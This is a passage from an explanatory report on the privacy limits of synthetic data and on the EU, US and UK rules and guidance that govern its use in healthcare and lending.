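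In the simplest case, an attacker needs only two counts. If 31 of a hospital's 400 patients have HIV, and 30 of the 399 patients other than one particular woman do, then she has it. Adding small errors to the counts prevents this calculation, but an attacker can combine many counts. Suppose the attacker knows who the 400 patients are, guesses which of them have HIV, and gets 100 wrong. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the number of cases in the guess will typically differ from the true number by about five. If the synthetic data give such counts to within one or two patients, an attacker with enough of them can rule out this guess and all others that are wrong about many people. Kulynych and colleagues trace the proof to Dinur and Nissim, who showed in 2003 that the number of counts needed is roughly proportional to the number of people.

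A generator can reach that number sooner than it seems. A table with 50 yes-or-no columns has 1,225 pairs of columns, so if it describes 500 patients, a generator guaranteed to get every pair almost exactly right answers more questions than there are patients. Kulynych and colleagues warn that even the pairs can be too many questions.

Differential privacy lets the holder choose which statistics to keep most accurate, though it doesn't remove the limit. The US Census Bureau did this for the 2020 census, after researchers had reconstructed individual answers from the tables of the 2010 census. It produced synthetic records that protect privacy and preserve a selected set of statistics, including the population counts needed to draw electoral districts. Users can rely on the statistics in this set. Critics object to the choices behind it and to its unequal effects on different groups, but the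 choices are public.

The limit means that no synthetic data generator can offer a hospital both full analytical value and full privacy for every analysis. If researchers need valid results for questions that nobody can list in advance, Kulynych and colleagues recommend giving them controlled access to the real data in a secure computing environment.

### What laws and official guidance require

None of the main official texts that apply to hospitals and lenders sets a numerical pass mark for synthetic data, and only one of them, the EU AI Act, is law.

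Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and developers must check them for biases and gaps. These rules also apply to synthetic records. A lender could therefore break the law by training a scorecard on data from a generator that dropped a group of borrowers, but the Act gives no figure for "sufficiently representative".

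The EU postponed these obligations in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Credit assessment is in the stand-alone group, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), while AI in medical devices can be in the embedded group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, lists delays in preparing technical standards as one of the reasons. Developers are therefore still waiting for much of the detail on how to comply.

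The Act also mentions synthetic data directly. Article 10(5) of the original Act let developers use sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, under strict conditions when they needed it to check a high-risk system for bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems developed by others. One condition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't serve this purpose effectively. Whether synthetic data are valid for a bias test is therefore a legal question. In the earlier example of teachers applying for loans, synthetic borrowers showed no discrimination when one group's approval rate was half the other's. A lender could cite a failure like that to justify using real data on race, with the safeguards that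 the law requires.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this exemption to their output. A university that builds a generator only for research therefore doesn't have to meet Article 10, but data protection law still covers the real patients' records.

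In the United States, the law requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug as effective. FDA guidance documents, by contrast, are recommendations. A January 2025 draft covers AI models that help produce evidence about drugs. It proposes that companies define the question and the model's exact role, assess the risk of a wrong answer, plan how to show that the model is credible, and then judge whether it is adequate for that role. This is close to the idea of validity for a named use, but the standard of proof would depend on the individual case. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models in applications for medical devices covers models based on physical or biological principles, so it could apply to a mechanistic patient simulator but not to a GAN fitted to hospital records.

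In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their main advice on models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, validation generally happens before a model is first used. If a bank must use a model before validating it, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limits and consider restricting its use. It should also compare the model's results with real outcomes, and analyse the model again before using it for a new purpose. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

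The guidance excludes generative AI. It applies to a scorecard trained on synthetic borrowers, because the scorecard is an ordinary statistical model. It probably also covers a Gaussian copula that generated those borrowers, but not a GAN or a language model, even though the earlier comparisons often found such generators less reliable. The Federal Reserve says that banks should still decide on suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative AI, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

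The most detailed advice on synthetic data comes from a UK expert group, but it is also the least official. The group's 2025 report, published by the FCA, says it is not guidance and does not represent the regulator's views. The group suggests "stage gates" at which a project stops unless it meets thresholds fixed in advance. The team checks before testing that the method suits the purpose, and before the model goes into use that the synthetic data improve it without adding new risks. The group also recommends training models on synthetic data and testing them on real data, and comparing which variables influence the predictions of models trained on each. It noticed that models trained on synthetic data sometimes rely too heavily on a few variables. It also says firms should record the data's purpose, assumptions and known limits, so that later users can tell what the data are unsuitable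 for.

The group leaves the thresholds to the firms. It judges quality relative to each use, so a single threshold for all uses would contradict its approach. But firms still have legal duties that no disclaimer removes. The report names the Equality Act 2010 and the FCA's Consumer Duty as relevant when synthetic data affect decisions such as credit scoring.

In an FCA consultation in 2022, 31% of respondents wanted the regulator to produce guidelines, standards or governance frameworks for synthetic data. In health care, the 2025 white paper *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, whose contributors include Yalic, reports uncertainty about legal rules and benchmarking standards, and calls for shared benchmarks. Shared benchmarks could make results from different generators easier to compare, but each hospital would still have to set a tolerance for its own decision.
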